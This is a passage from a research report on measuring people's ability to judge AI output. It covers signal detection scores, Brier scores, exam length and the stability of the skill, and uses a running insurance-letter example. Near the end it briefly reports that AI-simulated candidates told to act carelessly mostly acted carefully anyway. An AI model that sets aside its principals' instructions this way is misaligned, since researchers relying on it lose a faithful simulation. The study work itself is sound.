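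Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a much more engaging lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. Some of their 274 American participants played a language model going through training, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade everyone to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no good reason or book a particular hotel. The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For example, if 50% of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would have been.

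Persuasion fell in all three situations, even the appeal for a children's charity, where giving isn't a mistake. This looks like general wariness. However, the researchers point out that among people who paid, those with training gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the scammer ($43 against $61). This is suggestive, but it leaves out everyone who didn't pay. Neither the charity nor the hotel scenario had a right answer, so over-reliance and under-reliance can't be counted separately.

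### Noticing, checking and acting

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and letting the result change the decision, which most studies treat as one. A person can fail at any of these steps. The handler may doubt the burst-pipe letter but not open the policy, open it but overlook the last page, or find the extension but send the letter anyway because the queue is long.

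Giving people a procedure for checking AI output doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants assessed a language model's answers to difficult specialist questions, and some received a list of suggested lines of research. The list brought no overall benefit. In the first wave, people who had it did worse on all three main measures. The researchers suspect that it split their attention between their own reasoning and the list. In the second wave, participants could take more than 20 minutes, but few did.

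The details of a procedure also matter, in ways an employer couldn't predict from how sensible a checklist sounds. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested short prompts that make people stop and think while they review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People prompted to consider the plan's assumptions judged most accurately whether the work contained errors. People prompted to consider what-if questions did worse than those given no prompt.

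Experts don't necessarily act on their doubts either. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts reviewed its verdicts, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct verdicts, so they could partly tell wrong verdicts from correct ones. They could then revise their own ratings of the videos, but they did so about as often after a wrong verdict (21%) as after a correct one (17%).

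### From volunteers to daily work

In these experiments, unlike in observations of people at work, researchers plant the errors, so they know exactly which outputs are wrong. When they also assign people at random, they can tell what caused a difference. Qazi's first trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. But the share of errors people catch in such a trial is a poor estimate of the share they would catch in everyday work.

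One reason is that errors are far more common in experiments. They affected three of the doctors' six cases and four of the Estonian students' eight puzzles. When errors are rarer, suspicion delays many more good letters for each wrong one it stops. If the insurer's assistant gets ten letters out of 100 wrong, then at the Estonian students' rates, a handler who had read the text on AI's limits would stop 5.1 of the ten wrong letters instead of 4.4, but would hold up 33 of the 90 good ones instead of 17. The 16 extra delays are worthwhile only if a wrong letter does about 22 times as much harm as a delay. Those rates might not hold when errors are rare, since people who seldom meet a mistake may stop looking.

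Volunteers also behave differently from employees, though it is hard to say whether they are more or less careful. The doctors knew they were being studied and had come from a course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically, which probably made them more watchful than usual. But their mistakes could not harm anyone, which may have made them less careful. They also had no patient to question or examine, and the 12 minutes they had per case is more than some clinics allow and less than others do.

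Clerc's team tested students after two days, and the other experiments mostly tested people in the same session as the lesson, but a certificate usually stays valid for much longer. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial that will examine whether people who learn to evaluate AI advice can transfer the skill to new tasks. The trial had not started when its researchers registered it in August.

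An employer could learn more by running an experiment with its own staff. The insurer has to train its handlers in batches anyway, so it could randomly assign them to take the course in January or June. Between those months, it would recheck a sample of the letters each group approved or held back, and count the wrong letters sent and the right ones delayed.

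## How a test could score the ability to tell right AI output from wrong

An examiner could plant errors in AI output and count how many each candidate catches, but a fair score also has to count the good output each candidate rejects. Otherwise, a claims handler who rejected every AI-drafted letter would get full marks. The score's meaning also depends on how many errors the exam contains and how common they are.

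### Counting mistakes in both directions

Suppose an exam contains 100 letters, of which 50 are wrong. The examiner can calculate two rates for each candidate:

- hit rate (H) = wrong letters flagged ÷ all wrong letters
- false-alarm rate (F) = right letters flagged ÷ all right letters

Here are four invented candidates:

| Candidate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
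|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| D | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.33 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In this model every letter gives the candidate some amount of doubt. Wrong letters cause more doubt on average, but the two sets overlap, as two bell curves would. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The threshold is how much doubt the candidate needs before flagging a letter. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas:

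d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage to a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Candidate C has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a threshold of 0, which means no bias toward or against flagging. A negative threshold means the candidate flags letters readily. For candidate D, z would be infinite, so the table uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total.

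A test that counts only caught errors ranks candidate D first, then A, C and B. Ranking them by sensitivity puts C first and D last. Candidate A catches 45 wrong letters and B catches 30, but A also holds up 30 good letters, while B holds up five.

How an employer should respond to a handler's mistakes depends on whether the handler has low sensitivity or a badly placed threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they separate how well people detect an error from how readily they report one. A handler with a badly placed threshold may only need to learn the consequences of missing an error. Low sensitivity is harder to fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several things that can stop people noticing relevant cues, including poor interfaces,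 too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation or training.

A hits-only score can overstate how well people tell right AI output from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake news. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, which would be their score on a hits-only test. But when they disagreed and the AI was right, they rejected its advice 66% of the time. Together, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.43, because people mostly stuck to their first answer whoever was right. The figures are averages over quite different tasks, and they exclude cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start.

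Researchers often measure only over-reliance or only under-reliance on AI. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, though some of the others used measures that cover both.

A hit can also be accidental. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other AI systems, gives the example of an overseer that rejects 99% of wrong recommendations but also 58% of right ones. The study therefore also records "right-reason hits", where the overseer names the rule that the recommendation broke. The nursing exam's rule for linked answers would serve the same purpose in an exam for claims handlers.

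### Scoring stated probabilities

A yes-or-no flag doesn't distinguish a candidate who is certain that a letter is wrong from one who is slightly uneasy about it. An examiner can measure the difference by asking candidates for the probability that each letter is right.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worked out a way to score such answers in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Forecasters had complained for decades that scoring systems tempted them to forecast whatever earned the best score, which was not always what they expected to happen. The version of Brier's score that most people now use for yes-or-no questions is

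Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability that the letter is right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2 because it also counts the error on the opposite outcome. A candidate who gives the burst-pipe letter a 90% chance of being right scores 0.81 on it, and one who says 30% scores 0.09.

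Candidates score best by reporting their true confidence. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes a letter is 70% likely to be right can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 50%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Certainty-based marking, which University College London used for medical students, also rewards honest reporting but allows only three levels of confidence.

Brier also considered a forecaster with no skill. In one example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show that forecasts are useful. The most useful forecasts are usually close to 0 or 100%.

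### Perfectly calibrated and no use

A person is calibrated when their confidence matches how often they, or the AI they judge, turn out to be right. Suppose the insurer's assistant gets 98% of its letters right, and a handler rates every one 98% likely to be right. The handler is perfectly calibrated but can't pick out a single wrong letter, and sends the burst-pipe refusal as confidently as the rest.

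An AI's own confidence can also be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy but is the same for right and wrong answers.

The Brier score mixes the two qualities, but an examiner can separate them again with a formula that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) attributes to Winkler and Murphy:

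Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is q × (1 − q), where q is the share of letters that are right, so the candidate can't change it. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability a candidate states and how often the letters given that probability are right. Resolution measures how much the share of right letters varies between the groups that the candidate rates differently, so it is the part closest to discernment.

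Here is how four kinds of candidate would do on the exam where half the letters are wrong. The last two are like candidate C, who flags 80% of the wrong letters and 20% of the right ones.

| What the candidate says | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 98% every time | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 20% for flagged letters, 80% for the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
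| 1% for flagged letters, 99% for the rest | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The handler who says 98% every time is perfectly calibrated at work but scores terribly on the exam, because a far larger share of letters are wrong there than in the office. An examiner who scores probabilities therefore has to tell candidates roughly how many letters are wrong. Otherwise the exam penalises people for knowing how reliable their own assistant is.

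Using the real share of errors doesn't solve the problem. If 2% of letters are wrong, a candidate who says 98% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0196. Candidate C, with probabilities adjusted perfectly to that setting, scores 0.0188. The total score hardly distinguishes someone who catches four wrong letters in five from someone who catches none, so an exam should report resolution or d′ separately instead of relying on a single Brier score. Resolution ignores direction, however, so a candidate who was certain that every wrong letter was right and every right letter was wrong would get the maximum.

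In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured calibration and discernment in people judging AI answers. American volunteers read a language model's answer and explanation, then gave the probability that the answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions they were overconfident, expecting the AI to be right more often than it was. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one the higher probability about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal confidence scored about 75% to 78% on the same measure, and Candidate C would score about 88% if doubt follows bell curves.

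Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording of the explanation reflected the model's confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

The models in that study, such as GPT-3.5, are now old. The volunteers weren't experts in the subjects and had no policy to consult, so the results are weak evidence about trained claims handlers. But the study does show that an exam can collect these judgments fairly easily.

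Even with good calibration, weak discernment means withholding many right answers to avoid wrong ones. Yona's team simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. To get its error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. A reviewer who ranked them correctly only 59% or 60% of the time, as the volunteers did, would have to withhold even more right answers to reach the same error rate.

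### How many errors an exam needs

A candidate's hit rate in an exam is only an estimate of the rate they would show over many more letters. If the true rate is h and the exam contains n planted errors, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(h × (1 − h) / n)

With 20 planted errors and a true catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 17.5 points either way, so a handler who really catches 80% could easily score from 65% to 95%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 errors. The exam would also need a similar number of correct letters to measure false alarms as precisely. At three minutes a letter, the two sets together would take almost 25 hours.

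If the insurer uses 20 errors anyway and sets the pass mark at 15, a handler with a true catch rate of 80% will fail about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 65% will pass about one time in four.

Sensitivity is no easier to measure precisely, because it is subject to the random error in both rates. With 20 wrong letters and 20 correct ones, candidate C's d′ of 1.68 has a margin of error of about 0.9. The exam could not reliably tell C from A, who flags 60% of the correct letters.

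An insurer that only wants to pass or fail handlers needs fewer planted errors, because it doesn't need to know each person's exact rate. It would need about 54 to separate handlers who catch 60% of errors from those who catch 80%, while misclassifying about one in 20 of each group. With 54 correct letters added, the exam would take more than five hours at the same pace. Using one policy for several letters, on the model of the nursing cases, would save time but cover a narrower range of policies.

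Measuring calibration requires even more answers, because the examiner has to estimate a separate success rate at each level of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues gave each volunteer 40 questions. That was too few to calculate a calibration error for each person, as a certification exam would have to do, so they calculated it for whole groups.

Regulators who want to test human oversight face a similar trade-off. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists, which are simple but may not work, with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources and have to cover many different settings.

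### The same person with rarer errors

An exam may also mislead an employer about what a flag means. Take candidate C again, with 80% hits and 20% false alarms:

| | Exam | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong letters | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong letters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Right letters flagged | 10 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 7.5% |

In the exam, 40 of 50 flags are correct, compared with 16 of 212 at work. The person is equally good at telling right letters from wrong ones in both columns. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong in a given setting.

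C is still useful at work. A flagged letter is nearly four times as likely to be wrong as the average letter, and only four of the 788 letters that C sends are wrong. If a full check takes five minutes, checking the flagged letters takes under 18 hours and finds 16 errors, while checking all 1,000 takes about 83 hours and finds 20. But an insurer that expected four flags in five to be correct would find that only 16 of the 212 are, and handlers whose flags nearly always turn out to be wrong may stop flagging letters. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that errors become harder to notice when they are rare.

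### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much worse it is to miss an error than to hold up a good letter. With Locke and Robinson's payoffs simplified to two costs, the formula is

β = (share of letters that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a needless hold ÷ cost of a miss)

best threshold c = ln(β) ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A handler should flag a letter when that level of doubt is at least β times as common among wrong letters as among right ones. The table applies the formula to 1,000 letters and a handler with C's sensitivity:

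| Wrong letters in 1,000 | Cost of a miss, in needless holds | Best threshold (c) | Wrong letters stopped | Right letters held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.94 | 9 | 36 |
| 20 | 49 | 0 | 16 | 196 |
| 20 | 200 | −0.84 | 19 | 488 |

If errors are rare and a miss does no more harm than a delay, the handler should send nearly everything. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the handler should hold up about half of the good letters. So nobody can judge whether 80% hits and 20% false alarms is a good result without knowing how bad each kind of error is. When 20 letters in 1,000 are wrong, C's neutral threshold is right only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a delay.

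Suppose a handler has learned the best threshold for the third row and uses it on the exam where half the letters are wrong. The handler catches 46% of the errors, wrongly flags 4% of the good letters and gets 71% of answers right. Candidate C, who has the same sensitivity, gets 80%. A test that reports percentage correct would give the handler a lower score for using a threshold that suits the job, while d′ would be the same for both.

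An examiner could test the threshold separately by telling candidates the base rate and how much each kind of error matters, then changing both halfway through to see whether candidates adjust. They may not adjust enough, because Locke and Robinson note that healthy people commonly shift their threshold too little. In an experiment they reanalysed, people identified high and low tones, and a correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low". The best threshold was −0.4. People without symptoms averaged −0.13, and people with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05. Identifying tones is very different from checking letters, but an exam score might similarly depend on a candidate's state of mind.

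People also set bad thresholds with real AI advice. In one dataset that Berger's team reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Accepting more of its advice would have helped them, even if they got no better at telling when it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having a person and the AI decide independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. By their calculation, this beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it needs the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse when the AI was wrong, because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. An exam on insurance would be more useful to an insurer that worked this way than an exam on judging AI output.

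### A test that lets candidates use AI

So far the candidate has judged finished letters without help. The SIAA Standard, an exam that Peh and colleagues are developing, puts a live assistant on the test screen. Of its six competencies, three concern whether AI improves the person's work and three concern whether others can rely on the result. Discernment falls mainly under the competency they call Reliability.

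The assistant behaves as it normally would, mistakes included, except in the format where candidates check an AI draft. In that format, software inserts errors after the assistant has replied. The researchers had tried telling the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, but it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. The inserted errors are types that published studies often find in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support.

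The main threat to such an exam is a candidate who pastes in the task and submits whatever comes back. Peh's team calls the chance that this works the AI floor. More precisely, it is the success rate of the best shortcut that takes little effort and none of the skill. If the floor is g, and s is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the task, the chance of passing is

P = g + (1 − g) × s

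With a floor of one half, a borderline candidate, who can do the human part half the time, passes 75% of the time. Two things then change in what the result reveals about the candidate:

- A rise of 10 points in skill raises the pass rate by only 5 points. Information depends on the square of that response, so this cuts it to a quarter.
- Results become a little less random, because 75% is further from an even chance than 50% is. The random variation falls to three quarters of what it was.

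A quarter divided by three quarters is one third, so the exam needs three such tasks to provide as much information as one task with no floor. In general, a floor of g means the exam needs (1 + g) ÷ (1 − g) times as many tasks, or 1.2 times as many for a floor of 10% and 1.7 times for 25%. Weak candidates are much harder to measure. For someone who can do the human part only 10% of the time, a task with a floor of one half provides about an eleventh of the information it would with no floor.

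Examiners can estimate the floor before any candidate sees a task by having the model attempt it repeatedly. Peh's team screens new tasks with five runs, but if the model fails all five, the floor could still be as high as 45%. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 failures in a row. A test made up of tasks with a 45% floor would need about 2.6 times the usual number of tasks. The estimate also holds only until the model changes.

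### Questions with the AI switched off

After candidates submit their work, the exam switches the assistant off and asks short questions about what they sent. The candidate who sent the burst-pipe refusal might have to say how many days the letter allows a home to stand empty. "Thirty" would be correct because that is the number in the letter, and the candidate would lose marks separately for sending a wrong letter. Scoring the two separately distinguishes people who sent bad work from people who don't know what they sent. Peh's team cites a study of programming students in which about a third struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

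These questions make it harder to submit a letter without reading it. They don't measure discernment directly, because a handler can read the refusal carefully, describe it accurately and still believe it.

The checking tasks come closer to measuring this ability. They mix true but surprising statements with planted errors. Candidates earn separate credit for correcting the errors and for leaving the true statements alone, and they need both to reach the passing standard. Holding or refusing something that breaks no written rule also counts as a false alarm.

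The rule fails a candidate who rejects everything, but it is strict because each objective is all-or-nothing. If a task has three errors and three surprising truths, and a candidate must get all six right, Candidate C would pass about 26% of the time, and someone with 90% hits and 10% false alarms would pass about 53% of the time. Either could pass or fail any one task, so the exam would need several checking tasks to tell them apart. Peh and colleagues also recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

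If the materials supply every fact, the exam doesn't test knowledge of the job, which makes marking fair across professions. But it probably misses part of what helps a claims handler at work, such as knowing that policies often have extensions at the back.

### What the simulations found

Peh's team ran about 700 simulated attempts in late October 2026, mostly by pasting tasks into the model and marking its replies. Many familiar ways of making a task harder did not make it harder for the model. It noticed conflicting figures in all ten runs and did a multi-step calculation correctly in all five. When it had both a draft and the source, it corrected every error in the draft in all 15 runs across two sets.

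That last result is awkward for an exam of discernment, because a candidate could have the assistant do the checking. It is better news for the insurer, because asking the assistant to compare each letter with the whole policy may be an easy way to catch some mistakes before a person looks. But errors that an examiner plants may be easier for a model to find than its own.

Ten of the first 16 questions held up against a candidate who pasted the task once and copied the reply. Five others relied entirely on the questions with the AI off, and one had to ban AI. The researchers then considered better shortcuts, such as pasting the task in pieces or passing on each new message as it arrived. Only three of the ten held up in every condition. Two of those three depend on how the task is built, such as information arriving partway through, and had not been tested in simulated runs. The third was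 a checking task, which is mildly encouraging.

Some tasks worked only because the model had a bad habit that a careful person would correct. These tasks were fragile. When six facts were added to the materials of one task, without changing what a person had to do, the model showed the habit in four runs out of ten instead of nine.

One of the 155 copied answers passed, and the team has since revised that question. Another 85 reached the basic level, meaning the work was correct and safe but copied. The answers covered 12 questions, with about 13 runs each, and even if all 13 runs on a question failed, copied answers could still pass it up to about 21% of the time. The overall pass rate is also optimistically low, because the researchers had revised questions against the same model until copying failed.

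The team had no human candidates yet, so it also used AI to simulate people in 30 sittings. The careful simulated candidates passed five of six questions. When the researchers told the AI to be careless, by sharing too much information or over-checking, it mostly acted carefully anyway, so it is a poor stand-in for a claims handler with a long queue.

The research team's employer plans to sell the exam, and an AI assistant marked the runs and drafted the paper. The team set the passing standard without a panel of outside experts. It keeps the transcripts private to protect live questions, which is normal for a secure exam but means outsiders can't check the marking. The team says it still needs to test real people, some told to copy and some told to work carefully.

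## Whether this ability is stable across tasks and over time

An insurer that accepts a certificate for a year assumes that the handler who earned it will judge unfamiliar letters as well as those on the exam, and will still do so ten months later. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, but mostly on tasks other than checking letters.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) asked whether working well with AI is a distinct ability. They reanalysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models.

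Their statistical model gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Each question also has two difficulties. In either condition,

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a person one unit higher in ability answers correctly 73% of the time. Many people answered each question, so the model can distinguish a weak candidate from a hard question.

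A model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and with AI predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability per person. The two abilities correlated at only 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to estimate. If both abilities follow bell curves, someone in the top half alone has a 61% to 72% chance of being in the top half with AI. An exam that bans AI would therefore rank people somewhat differently from one that allows it.

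### Gaining from AI and rejecting its mistakes

People did 16 percentage points better with Llama and 24 points better with GPT-4o than without AI. But a person can gain from an assistant by asking good questions and accepting good answers, without catching a bad one. Riedl and Weidmann's "ability with AI" covers all of this, including deciding what to delegate and how to write the prompt.

Their data suggest that catching mistakes is not the main part of the skill. If it were, the skill would help most on questions the AI tends to get wrong. After the researchers removed the part of the skill that solo ability could predict, it helped more on questions the AI tends to get right. People also improved on questions the AI usually failed alone, and those who gained most on these tended to gain most on the others (correlation 0.80). But they could question the chatbot and steer it towards a better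 answer, so improving on those questions did not require them to reject anything.

A claims handler who receives a finished letter has less to work with. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues that is closer to this situation. In it, 1,338 people saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation before responding, and 283 others worked alone. The table shows how much better or worse people did with AI than without it, in percentage points.

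| Task | AI's accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging book reviews | 84% | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Judging beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| Logic questions | 65% | +24.7 | −14.2 |

People with AI did better on average in all three tasks, but they did worse than people working alone on all 23 items that the AI got wrong. They also differed a lot from one another in how readily they deferred to the AI, and on two of the tasks they differed almost as much in deference as in judgment.

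Someone who accepts almost everything an AI assistant writes can score well without good judgment if the assistant is usually right. Suppose one handler accepts 95% of the assistant's letters, right or wrong, while another accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If the assistant gets 95% of letters right, the first handler makes the correct decision 90.5% of the time and the second 78.5%. If it gets only 60% right, the first falls to 59% and the second to 68%. An exam built around a very accurate assistant would therefore rank the first handler higher, even though that handler can't tell right letters from wrong ones.

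### Perspective-taking as a habit and as a passing effort

Riedl and Weidmann tried to explain why some people work better with AI. They had a language model rate each person's prompts from 0 to 5 for signs of perspective-taking, which psychologists call theory of mind. These signs included telling the AI something it couldn't know, asking it to confirm an approach and challenging its answer. People with higher ratings did better with AI. The link between the ratings and how well people did without AI was weaker and could be zero.

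Perspective-taking could be a lasting trait, or it could vary from question to question. To separate the two, the researchers compared a person's rating on each question with that person's average on all the other questions. Both the average (coefficient 0.27) and the deviation from it (0.09) predicted how helpful the AI's replies were, so people seem to have a usual level but also vary around it.

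An exam could detect a certified handler's usual level of effort, but it can't show whether they will make that effort late on a Friday. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also suggests that reliance depends partly on the moment of decision. People's overall assessments of the AI were related to how often they asked for its advice, but not to whether they relied on it. But people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied on the advice more, so habit also matters.

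The perspective-taking result has several weaknesses. A language model rated both the prompts and the replies, and the rating scheme counted "hello" and "thanks" as signs of perspective-taking. A clear prompt could also get a better reply whether or not its author had thought about what the AI knew. "Trait" here means a tendency that lasted through nine questions, which is little evidence that it would last a year.

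Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individual users. Each person answered only three questions alone, so the typical uncertainty about one person's solo ability (0.91 on the model's scale) exceeded the spread between people (0.85). Their method can describe a population of 667 people well without showing who ranks highest, but a certificate has to assess each person individually.

### Why one task predicts the next so weakly

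More questions help only if they cover enough different tasks. Candidates who are equally good overall can do well on different tasks, which psychometricians call the person-by-task effect. Peh and colleagues describe it as the central difficulty that performance testing ran into in the 1990s, and cite Shavelson and colleagues (1993), who found that success on one task only weakly predicts success on another.

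A simplified version of the formula they give shows how many tasks an exam needs:

dependability = P ÷ (P + T ÷ n)

P measures how much people differ in overall ability, T measures how much their results shift from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. A dependability of 1 would mean that a different set of tasks would give the same ranking. If T is four times P, one task gives a dependability of 0.20, which is also the expected correlation between any two tasks. Four tasks give 0.50, and 16 give 0.80.

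A second examiner can't show whether a candidate's judgment holds across tasks, because both examiners watch the candidate do the same task. A claims handler who used to be a plumber may spot every mistake in a letter about a burst pipe and miss an obvious mistake in one about jewellery.

A live assistant adds to the problem because it can give different replies to the same prompt, so one candidate may get an obvious mistake and another a subtle one. If these differences add variation equal to P, the exam needs 20 tasks instead of 16 to reach the same dependability.

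Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that some people gain more from AI on hard questions while others gain more on easy ones, which might suggest that the skill carries over well. But nobody answered the same question with AI twice, so it's impossible to tell from their data whether someone did badly on a question because of a particular weakness or bad luck.

### General skill or subject knowledge?

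If discernment is a general skill, an insurer could trust a certificate that a handler earned by checking bank letters, but if discernment is mostly knowledge of the subject, the insurer would learn little from the certificate.

The best evidence for a general skill comes from research on metacognitive ability, which is how well people's confidence distinguishes their own right answers from their wrong ones. This is closely related to judging an AI's answers, but not the same. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared people's metacognitive scores on four tasks involving memory, vision and mental control, and found correlations in five of the six pairs of tasks.

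Later studies found a smaller general component. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* covers ten tasks and reports weak generality, with perceptual tasks in one cluster and cognitive tasks in another. In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) found that different kinds of task shared at most 15% to 20% of the variation between people. That is a correlation of at most about 0.45, so a person in the top half on one kind of task has at most about a 65% chance of being in the top half on another.

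Surprisingly, Lund's team found that people's ability to know when to doubt their own answers correlated least between two tests of factual knowledge, one on nutrition and one on global economics, although the tests looked alike and were equally hard. Having this ability on one test was a poor predictor of having it on the other. This weakens the case for a general certificate, because office work depends heavily on factual knowledge.

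Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgment of AI either. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 laypeople recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example whether it recognised effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4's advice was right on 16 of every 20 items. The first three rows below are the published results for the version that showed the AI's verdict without an explanation. The last two are calculated from them.

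| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Rejected right advice | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes than the laypeople did, but they also rejected more of its good advice. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, was almost identical to the laypeople's, though they were more suspicious. Since the AI was usually right, this extra suspicion lowered their accuracy.

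Chen's team calls this a paradox of expertise, but without AI the tutors did no better than the laypeople, so they had little relevant expertise to apply. They were also 22 years old on average, and both groups had just completed a short lesson on effective praise. The study is better evidence about people who have reason to think of themselves as experts than about people who know more.

Experience seems to help when it brings real skill, as it did for the radiologists who rated mammograms alongside wrong AI suggestions. Overall, the evidence suggests that discernment is mostly subject knowledge, with a small general component that might include a readiness to check. An insurer should therefore test handlers on the kinds of policy it sells, and test them again if they move from home to motor insurance.

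### How far a person's score repeats

Metacognition researchers have also tested whether the same person gets the same score on another day. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 ways of scoring this ability. For the retest, Rahnev used data on 70 people who judged whether a grid contained more X's or more O's, 500 times a day for six days, and rated their confidence each time.

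The table gives the average correlation between days for scores based on 400 judgments. The last column shows the chance that someone in the top half on one day is also in the top half on another, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Score | Correlation between days | Chance of repeating a top-half result |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Above 0.86 | At least 83% |
| Sensitivity (d′) on the task itself | 0.84 | 82% |
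| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.75 | 77% |
| M-Ratio | 0.42 | 64% |

M-Ratio, the field's standard measure, adjusts for how well a person does the task, so that people don't appear to have more insight just because they found the task easy. When calculated from 50 judgments instead of 400, its correlation between days was only 0.16. For comparison, *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* reports retest correlations of 0.80 for a version of the Stroop test, in which people must ignore a misleading word, and 0.57 for a memory test.

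If an insurer certified the top half of its claims handlers using a score with the same test-retest reliability as M-Ratio, more than a third of those certified would miss the cut on a second attempt, even with 400 judgments per person. Rahnev recommends at least that many for research on individual differences, which is far more than any exam on when to trust AI could include.

A test provider could easily fail to notice that scores change over time. When Rahnev compared scores from people's odd-numbered judgments with scores from their even-numbered ones, the correlations were above 0.96 for all 17 measures with 400 judgments. A provider that checked its exam this way could truthfully report excellent reliability even if the scores changed the following week.

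A score can also be repeatable without measuring skill. Average confidence was the most repeatable score in the table, but it only measures how sure people tend to feel. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* describes a questionnaire whose items correlated well with one another, yet people who rated their own monitoring higher were generally worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on reasoning puzzles.

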